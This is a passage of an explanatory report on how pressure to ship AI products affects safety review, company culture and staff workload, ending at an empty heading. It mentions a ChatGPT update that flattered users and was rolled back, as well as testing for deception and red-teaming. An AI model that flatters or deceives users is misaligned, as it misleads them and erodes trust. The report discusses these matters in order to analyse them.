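# Pressure to turn AI research into public products: effects on company culture, workload and safety review

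## How AI research becomes a public product, and where safety review comes in

Several of the companies that sell artificial intelligence began as research laboratories, and others, such as Google and Microsoft, have research laboratories inside them. Their researchers train new AI models, and then they or their close colleagues turn those models into chatbots, coding tools and other products for the public or paying customers. That second job is research-to-product conversion. Safety review runs alongside this conversion and includes all the testing and judgement, before and after release, of whether a system could cause serious harm. Review takes time, and a company that wants to launch before its rivals has little time for it.

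Critics and some former employees say that rushing products to market has weakened safety review. The companies reply that they test heavily and that public use exposes faults no laboratory would find. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a model gets from the laboratory to the public and at which points someone could delay or stop its release.

### From training run to launch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which often overlap: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review process as of May 2025. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

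Developers and data workers begin by gathering and cleaning text, images and other material. In pre-training, engineers then train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Safety reviewers can ask the data team to filter out dangerous material, and they can test unfinished versions during training, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests. They could also call for a halt, though that would leave a lot of very expensive hardware idle.

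Post-training makes the base model useful. People write examples of good answers, or take them from existing models, and the model learns to imitate them. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At OpenAI the signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight the team gives each signal shapes how the finished product behaves, so a reviewer who finds a fault later will often send the model back to this stage. Product engineers then add a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests or replies. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. Because the filters are separate from the model, a reviewer can ask for a better filter when retraining would take too long.

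OpenAI's staff then test the candidate model internally with fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced colleagues also talk to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations cover what a malicious user could do with the model and how it answers people who ask about suicide or health. For its most capable models, the company also tests whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it brings in red teams, who try to make the system misbehave.

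Some of these tests are "blocking", meaning a bad result can stop the launch, while others only track progress. In May 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked trends. The company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. When a company says it "tested for" some danger, the kind of test matters, because a reviewer with a tracking test can do little more than warn people.

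Outside testers may include hired red-teamers, government AI institutes and independent evaluation groups. They examine a near-final system during the testing window, the time they have with it before its planned release. They can report what they find and press for changes, but unless a law or contract gives them more power, the company decides what to change, whether to release the system and how much the testers see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". At OpenAI, a small trial on real users follows the safety checks. Some people get the new version, and staff compare its ratings and patterns of use with those of the old one.

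*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the release decision as the point where companies use the results of their risk evaluation. This point is a release gate if the company has a rule that a product may not go forward until named people have approved it on stated evidence. Those people can approve the product, demand changes, delay it or stop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists demands that a government regulator might make: more tests, more safeguards around the model, or further post-training on different data. A company's own reviewers could ask for the same things. Nearly all of these demands put the launch date at risk, so a date that leaders have already announced matters a great deal to the people deciding. The evidence may also conflict, as it did for OpenAI when the scores for the flattering update looked good but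 some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

A company usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) with a major launch. It reports the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Much of what outsiders know about a particular review comes from this card, which the company writes itself.

After launch, engineers and safety staff watch usage and complaints. They can change the model's standing instructions, tighten filters or bring back the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its model flatter users on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. These fixes work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an "open-weight"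 model, whose inner numbers anyone may download.

Some in the industry see monitoring as the most important part of the process. Under iterative deployment, companies release systems in steps and improve the safeguards based on what they learn from use. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, in early 2023. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Mehdi but disagrees, arguing that products should stay in the laboratory until developers have fully tested them. Mehdi has a point, since some faults only show up among large numbers of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. But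 this gap can be a reason for caution as much as for an early launch.

In practice, companies also don't always follow these steps in order. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, so a model may be writing code for its makers before anyone has considered releasing it to the public. A safety review required only before public launch comes too late for that use. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, also make the steps harder to separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps three standard stages (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) but acknowledges that agents blur the boundaries, since tests before deployment reveal little about what an agent will do once it is running.

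### What production pressure is

Production pressure means demands from leaders, rivals or investors to deliver sooner or to deliver more, as the people doing the work feel them. Older fields tend to define the term to include harm to safety. *Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007), a commentary on a hospital error, quotes a 1994 definition that refers to "overt or covert pressures and incentives" on staff to put production ahead of safety. Under that definition, production pressure always weakens safety, so there is no point in asking whether it does. The plainer meaning leaves that question open and includes harmless pressure, such as a deadline that makes a team drop a pointless feature.

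Leaders apply the pressure mainly by setting deadlines, moving staff and computing power between projects, and choosing the measures by which they judge people, such as launches, users or revenue. Guidance for the energy industry describes all three in different terms. *Safety Culture Threat*, from the Canada Energy Regulator, which oversees pipelines among other things, lists among the signs of production pressure deadlines based on overly optimistic assumptions, too little time or too few resources for the work, and rewards that lean heavily towards output.

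When an AI company fixes a launch date and a training run finishes late, less time is left for testing. Safety tests also need chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. The measures used to judge employees affect safety review more slowly. An engineer whose promotion depends on shipping has a reason to see a reviewer's question as an obstacle, even if no manager has ever spoken against safety. A "code red", a leadership order to drop other work and concentrate on one urgent goal, can change deadlines, chip allocation and performance measures in a single afternoon.

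### Safety culture, in terms that outsiders can check

Official definitions of safety culture describe what people value. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it as the core values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment to put safety above competing goals. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* adds nine traits, and says that they matter most when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. Values are hard to study because nobody can see them. The National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) makes this point about research on organisational culture in general, and adds that anyone who writes a questionnaire about a culture must first assume what that culture is like.

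A more workable definition of safety culture is the shared habits that determine whether people notice, report and act on hazards when doing so has downsides. Three parts of it leave visible evidence: what the organisation rewards, who can say no, and what people discuss openly.

Rewards often contradict a company's stated priorities. According to *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, a study of risky behaviour at work, employees may say that safety has priority while doing whatever is most likely to earn a reward. The study also treats production pressure and safety climate as separate, so an organisation can have high levels of both or of only one. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who studied organisations, named six main ways in which leaders embed a culture. According to the summary in *Embedding Mechanisms*, they include what leaders regularly measure, how they allocate resources, and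 how they hand out rewards and status. Executives create production pressure through nearly the same decisions, which makes it hard to improve the culture without changing the schedule.

People may have formal authority to stop work but be unable to use it. Carayon describes NUMMI, a car plant where managers told assembly workers they could stop the line when something went wrong. Workers who did so looked like the weak link and felt they had let down colleagues further along, so in practice stopping the line was not an option. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that permission to raise a concern at an AI company is worth having, but changes the outcome only if the company has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. They list safety review without veto power among the hazards in AI development.

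One can judge how open discussion is by whether employees tell their superiors bad news and what happens to those who do. Managers have great influence on this. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* reports earlier findings that, when production pressure is high, employees look to their own manager for cues about how much risk to take.

Very little of this is visible from outside an AI company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve companies and gave eight of the companies 10% or less for risk culture. Those scores are poor, but they grade what companies wrote down, and a company could behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

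### From papers to products

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had about 50 employees the following year, and its early releases were largely tools for other researchers. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had made its name with scientific papers and game-playing programs. OpenAI had begun to move beyond pure research by 2019, when it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The turning point came in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It quickly became a mass-market product, which gave OpenAI's rivals a reason to hurry.

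By the autumn of 2026 the former laboratories were very large businesses. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, reported $16.96 billion for the same quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cautions that the two companies count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, and Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September, according to a company registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of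 $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put its quarterly performance nearly 20% below internal projections. Missed projections and heavy losses tend to make investors ask when the next product is coming.

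### The kinds of evidence

Outsiders can't sit in on release decisions, so the evidence comes from several sources, all flawed. Insiders know the most. In 2024, for example, nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly warned of a reckless and secretive culture. But people who speak out often have a grievance, and they may have seen only one part of the company. System cards and published explanations of failures are biased the other way, because the company chooses what to include. The silence of current staff doesn't prove much either, since many own shares.

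Academic researchers have interviewed people who work on the safety and fairness of AI products. These studies include ordinary employees who would never testify or talk to a newspaper, but those who volunteer for an interview may be more troubled, or more committed, than those who decline.

Most experiments and surveys on haste concern work outside AI. In the 1994 study that Carayon cites, 49% of the anaesthetists surveyed had seen a colleague pressed to work in a way they thought unsafe. The survey figure doesn't show how many patients were harmed. Carayon's commentary concerns an anaesthetist who took the wrong drug from a refrigerator while covering for a sick colleague, a mistake they had never made before. Carayon thinks it logical to blame the rush, at least partly, but admits that this is difficult to prove.

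Inquiries into accidents at reactors, on spacecraft and in aircraft factories are the most thorough, because investigators can often demand documents and question witnesses. Kroll and colleagues apply lessons from such disasters to AI, and reject the idea that AI is too new for them to apply. The analogy is strongest for managers, schedules and unwelcome news, which are much the same everywhere, and weaker for the technology. Inquiries follow disasters and leave out rushed projects that ended well, so their reports alone are not enough to estimate how often haste leads to harm.

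## Theories of why release deadlines weaken safety review

A company can have both a rushed launch and a poor safety review without one causing the other. Economists, engineers and sociologists have described at least five ways a rush could weaken the review. The differences matter because a company that misjudges the cause will probably choose the wrong fix. None of the five theories was developed from data on release decisions at AI companies, so for now they are guesses, though someone with access to a company's records could check them.

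### Paying for what managers can count

Managers can easily count launches, but careful review is much harder to measure because thorough and lazy reviewers may both find nothing wrong with a system. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what an employer should do when one job includes both easily measured tasks and tasks that are hard to measure. They began with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill whatever was on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

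Suppose an engineer spends s hours a week shipping a product and v hours reviewing it. The employer pays a fixed wage F plus a bonus b for each hour of shipping, so pay = F + b × s. The engineer's effort, C(s + v), depends only on the total number of hours. An extra hour of either task is equally tiring, but only shipping raises pay. If b is above zero, an engineer who cares only about pay and effort therefore does no review.

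Suppose the engineer will happily work 40 hours for the fixed wage and finds each hour after that $5 more unpleasant than the one before. Suppose also that s hours of shipping and v hours of review are worth the square root of s × v to the company, in thousands of dollars, so an unreviewed product is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the engineer doesn't mind how the 40 hours are divided, so he or she follows an instruction to spend 20 on shipping and 20 on review, and the company gets $20,000 of value. If the company adds a bonus of $50 for each hour of shipping, the engineer works 50 hours and spends them all on shipping. The company gets no value from the work, even though the engineer works 25% more hours.

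Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. When one task is vital and nobody can measure it, the best contract of this form pays no bonus for the other task, even if the worker doesn't mind an unpredictable income. They use this to explain why homeowners, who hate building delays, rarely offer their contractor a bonus for finishing on time. The contractor would earn it by paying less attention to detail.

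The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two tasks compete for the same hours. If good tests save an engineer days of debugging, review and shipping help each other, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula then favours a larger shipping bonus. Engineers may also care about safety for its own sake. It would count against the theory if a company raised its rewards for launches and its reviewers still spent as long and found as many faults as before. The article's evidence concerns other trades. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff where they had trouble measuring what each person sold. That fits the theory of pay, but it doesn't show that anyone neglected safety.

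### A queue in front of the reviewers

A conscientious team with no bonuses can still run out of time. In a standard queueing model, one review team takes requests in order. Requests arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If the times between requests and the lengths of reviews both follow exponential distributions, the average time from request to finished review is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). The table applies this formula to a team that can complete five reviews a month.

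| Requests per month | Average time to a finished review | Reviews unfinished after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | half a month | 14% |
| 4 | one month | 37% |
| 4.75 | four months | 78% |

Going from 4 requests a month to 4.75 adds less than a fifth to the workload but quadruples the time a request takes to get through review. Random requests come in clumps, and at 4.75 a month a team has hardly any of the quiet weeks it needs to clear the backlog from busy ones.

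Now suppose that leaders fix each launch for one month after the request. Waiting can no longer delay the launch, so the team has to shorten its reviews. To bring the average time from request to finished review back down to one month, the team must work at a rate of 5.75 reviews a month, or about 5.2 days on each one instead of 6. This 13% cut in the work removes three months of delay, but nobody knows what the team would have found in the missing 0.8 of a day. Since 37% of the reviews would still overrun the month, reviewers would have to shorten those even more.

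Real launches are less random than this. Companies plan major models many months ahead, and they can shorten a queue by scheduling well or borrowing staff from another team. The formula probably fits the steady flow of smaller updates and features better than the release of a flagship model. It would fail as an explanation if reviewers spent as many hours on each system in crowded months as in quiet ones, which a company could quickly check from its own timesheets.

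### The capability trap

In the queue formula, the team's capacity is a given. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, argue that pressure gradually destroys that capacity. They did more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, cars, semiconductors and telecommunications, and simulated what they saw.

Managers who want more output can get people to work longer, or they can improve the way the work is done. Improvement lasts, but it may take a few months for a simple machine process and several years for product development. So managers with an urgent target tend to choose longer hours. Once people can't add more hours, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, because equipment and skills take time to decay. When they do decay, output falls short of the target again, and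 managers push harder. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "better-before-worse", and the cycle it starts is the capability trap.

On a safety team, the neglected work might be automating a test or writing down how the last model failed. A reviewer who skips both finishes this month's review sooner but has to start next month's from scratch.

Repenning and Sterman think that managers learn the wrong lesson from experience with pressure. In their example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure. Each worker finds two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and takes the other four from training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and so overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. Staff also mislead managers by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called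 the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects and hoped that someone else's would be discovered first.

The best evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran 10–15% less of the time. Some plants then joined a programme that taught staff about the trap through a simulation game and moved effort into planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had put the programme into practice by the end of 1993, but rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants outside it. This is decent evidence that a plant can escape the trap, although the plants that joined may already have had keener managers.

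This evidence is still about pumps rather than AI safety review. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract that applies the idea to American health care, notes that the theory began with maintenance and process improvement in manufacturing. AI companies may have a way out of the trap that a chemical plant doesn't, because their models can write some of the tests, but someone with spare time still has to check that the tests are good. The theory would not fit a safety team that kept improving its tools year after year under heavy pressure, with no later decline in the quality of its reviews.

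### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

The engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how organisations can become less safe while everything seems to be going well, unlike a team in the capability trap, which sees its performance fall. He pictures work as movement inside a space with three edges, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do things. Management pushes them away from the financial edge and their own tiredness pushes them away from the workload edge, so over time they move towards the edge of safety.

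Backup protections make the movement harder to see. When a hazardous plant has several layers of defence, breaking one has no visible effect, and the person who breaks it can't tell which others have already stopped working. An AI company might have a red team, a filter on the model's answers and staff who monitor use. The red team might finish early because the filter exists, and the people who run the filter might loosen it because they assume the red team was thorough.

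In a study of the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such departures come to feel normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, for what seems a good reason, and nothing bad happens. It takes the good outcome as evidence that the departure was safe, and the new practice becomes the standard from which it judges the next departure. For example, a team might cut a six-week testing window to five weeks for one urgent launch, and the next manager in a hurry might ask to cut it to four. No one involved feels that they are breaking a rule, whereas in Rasmussen's account people may know that they are saving money or effort.

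Good outcomes are weak evidence that a shortcut is safe when disasters are rare. If a shortcut gives each release a 1% chance of causing serious harm, a company that takes it 50 times still has about a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm. Its staff could then wrongly cite those 50 releases as proof that the shortcut is safe.

However, some departures from procedure are not drift. Rasmussen notes that people never follow rules to the letter, that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly, and that nuclear plant operators often have sensible reasons for changing their instructions. A team that drops a test may have learned that the test was useless. Whether the decision was drift depends on whether the team had evidence about the test itself or only a run of launches without an accident.

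Drift is also easy to see in hindsight. Rasmussen relies on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and accident inquiries usually leave out organisations that avoided disaster. The most useful evidence against the theory would come from organisations that were under the same pressure for years and kept their standards.

### Racing against rivals

Much of the production pressure in an AI company comes from outside it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

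A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, the team keeps full safety, s = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

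When enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. Adding teams usually raises the risk in this model, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill. If enmity is 0.5 and skill matters a lot (μ = 5), the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

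The model has one race, one prize and one choice of safety level, while AI companies release products every few months and watch each other constantly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while both face the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms slow to the pace of safety research. At risk levels in between, either can happen. So even firms that care only about profit may hold back if they believe the danger is large and would end their own profits too.

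People may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that attitudes to risk would explain who took chances. In a further analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind.

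That second result fits the race theory, but the researchers looked for it only after their main predictions had failed. They also kept the level of competition the same throughout, so the experiment can't show that people would have been more careful without a rival. A harder test of the theory would compare a company's testing when a competitor is close behind with its testing when it has a comfortable lead. If the testing were similar in both cases, competition would be a poor explanation for the hurry.

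### Why caution can pay

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, suggest that the consequences of selling unsafe drugs deter them. Customers avoid a company with a bad reputation, injured people sue it, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market. AI companies face the same three incentives, which the race model of Armstrong and colleagues mostly leaves out.

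Their argument uses a simple payoff table, which hypothetical numbers can illustrate. Suppose a company gets 3 points if it and its rival are both careful and 1 point if both rush. It gets 4 if it rushes while the rival is careful, and 0 if it is careful while the rival rushes. Rushing then earns one point more whatever the rival does, although both companies would be better off if both were careful. Now suppose lawsuits, fines and lost customers reduce a rushing company's score by 2 points on average. Rushing then earns 2 points if the rival is careful and −1 if the rival rushes, while being careful still earns 3 and 0, so being careful is the better choice in both cases. The companies can still compete just as hard on everything else.

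When the penalty is too small to decide a company's choice by itself, the choice also depends on how much the company trusts its rival to be careful. Let p be the chance that the rival will be careful. Let a and b be the company's payoffs from being careful when the rival is careful or rushes, and let c and d be its payoffs from rushing in the same two cases. The company should be careful if p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d. From this, Askell and colleagues derive five conditions for cooperation. Companies need to trust each other, to gain a lot when all are careful, to lose little if they are careful alone, to gain little by rushing alone, and to suffer when everyone rushes.

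They also doubt that being first is always much of an advantage. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think latecomers often do better.

But Askell and colleagues admit that the rewards for caution are probably weaker in AI than elsewhere. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the company may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product and can't punish the company by leaving. Courts can't collect more than a company owns, so the threat of liability is weakest as a deterrent against the worst outcomes. Concern for reputation is likely to do much more to prevent faults that users can see, such as a chatbot insulting them, than to stop a company from skipping a test for some rare danger.

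### Where the remedies conflict

Holmstrom and Milgrom would weaken the rewards for shipping or split the work, giving review to people on a steady wage and letting the product team keep its bonuses. They acknowledge that employers can't always separate the two kinds of work, since any worker can trade care for speed within a single task. Rasmussen, by contrast, expects line managers to make safety part of their ordinary decisions where regulators set safety goals instead of detailed rules, and considers a separate safety organisation obsolete. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, that arrangement is dangerous because a manager responsible for both the launch date and the product's safety can measure only the date. Rasmussen's plan seems workable only if the launch bonus is also removed.

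Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait for review, but the gain can disappear if leaders use the spare capacity to approve more launches. At 4.75 requests a month, raising capacity from 5 reviews a month to 5.5 cuts the average time from four months to about 40 days. Approving half a launch more each month returns the average to four months. Rasmussen expects something like this whenever an organisation widens its safety margin, because people adapt and use the margin up. Repenning and Sterman would use the new hours to improve tools and protect those hours from the next deadline, which takes patience. When BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach as Du Pont, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months before the benefits came through.

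A company can also set fixed limits, such as a minimum testing window or a release gate that no executive may skip. Rasmussen prefers clear, visible boundaries that staff learn to work close to over campaigns for a better safety culture, since a campaign works only while someone sustains it. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly find that employers do well to rely on restrictions when they can't measure performance.

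If rivals cause the hurry, though, one company's limits will achieve little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, lowers that chance to about 54%. Limiting how much computing power every company may put into making models more capable lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger, and Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example as an input. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers alone may not solve the problem. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary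 agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that the Accord's safety audits would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

Those who want to change the competition disagree about whether secrecy helps. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when no team knows how skilled anyone is, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. The case for openness is stronger because AI companies react to each other all the time, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model choose once and cannot react.

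## Long hours and hurried decisions: staff reports and experiments

A tired reviewer may miss a fault that a rested one would catch, even without a launch bonus or a competitor to worry about. How much this matters depends on how long people at AI companies work and how badly hurry and tiredness affect their judgement. Nearly everything outsiders know about the hours comes from journalists. The evidence on judgement comes from experiments in psychology, medicine and software, none of which involved people reviewing an AI system.

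### How long people work

In August 2026 the BBC published accounts from current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about their jobs. According to TechSpot's summary, *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs…* (2026), some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes of more than 90 hours a week, or almost 13 hours a day without a day off. One former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and described regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except during sprints before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

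TechSpot describes four of the people who spoke: the former OpenAI employee, one current and one former employee of Meta, and Amin Shali, who had left Google in May. It doesn't say how many employees the 90-hour figure is based on, or identify anyone as a safety reviewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have almost 10,000 employees between them, so these accounts show that such weeks happen but not how often.

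Earlier reports also described long hours. Olson and Bobrowsky (2025), in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest laboratories were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several compared it to war. Their article first appeared in The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS repeated the claim in *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, but wrote that working for America's AI giants "means putting in 80 to 100-hour weeks", as if this applied to everyone there.

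At smaller companies, long hours can be an official expectation. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed…*, describes start-ups that expect a 72-hour week of 12-hour days, six days a week. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote in the same month that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm across AI start-ups. Journalists tend to hear more from people who work extreme hours than from those who work ordinary ones, so these reports don't establish how common such weeks are. To find out, a company would have to publish its working hours, or a researcher would have to survey a random sample of its staff.

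Some people choose these hours. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher whom Olson and Bobrowsky interviewed, had given up social media and got a comparable thrill from reading colleagues' theories on the company's internal chat. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers worry about losing bargaining power as AI automates more of their work, which gives them a reason to earn as much as possible now. Enthusiasm may also offer some protection against burnout. A 2026 Lenny's Newsletter survey of technology workers in general placed 41% of respondents in an optimistic group, which was also the least burned out.

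Others had less choice. The two Meta employees said that colleagues spoke of being "drafted" onto AI teams, and the former employee said that people who refused had to quit. Meta declined to comment but has reportedly since softened the practice. Shali said that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, that other internal systems then failed more often, and that engineers outside the AI teams often had to work through the night to fix them. Google also declined to comment.

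### Illness and leave

The most relevant health report concerns staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI models, some before release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of them had taken leave for mental health reasons or received professional counselling, according to Lee Won-ji's *Are we creating a monster?* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews. Four people familiar with the matter attributed this to the intense testing before each new model came out and the strain of watching the technology improve and spread faster than expected.

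The institute's staff work to the companies' launch dates, even though the institute sells no products and pays no launch bonuses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. The testers may have had the model for some time before the announcement, so they may have had more than six days to test it. Still, the companies' schedules evidently put pressure on outside testers as well as on their own.

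Lilian Weng's case is better documented but harder to interpret. Weng co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and left in late July 2026. In her farewell note, she wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, which quotes the note from a Business Insider report, adds that Weng had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She had felt guilty about trying to rest while the lab was hurrying to release Inkling, its first open-weight model.

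Within days Weng was back at OpenAI, working on how to use AI to build better AI, which sounds tiring. But Axios reports that she had blamed the demands of being a co-founder and wanted a more focused position, so running a company may have worn her out as much as the launch did.

Other well-known departures are weaker evidence. Fidji Simo stepped back from a senior role at OpenAI in the same month, after a chronic illness flared up. Greg Yang, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, left in January 2026 with Lyme disease. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Yang thought the infection was old and that the symptoms had appeared only after "I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system". He may be right, but he was guessing at the cause of his own illness, and executives in every industry fall ill.

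*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports results from a survey that was not about AI companies. Of the respondents, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Most relevant to safety review, 52% said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Halle, writing on the same forum, puts the sample at around 80 people and says some worked on animal welfare and other causes. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and people who are struggling may be more willing to answer a survey about mental health.

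Commenters on that post disagree about the cause. Some blame ordinary features of ambitious careers, such as long hours, competition for status and a string of short-term positions, and point to similar complaints among young academics. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports another explanation from a senior programme manager, who thinks burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. If the manager is right, shorter hours would only partly help. In interview studies, staff who work on unfairness and other harms of AI products describe similar burnout.

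### Hurry and what people notice

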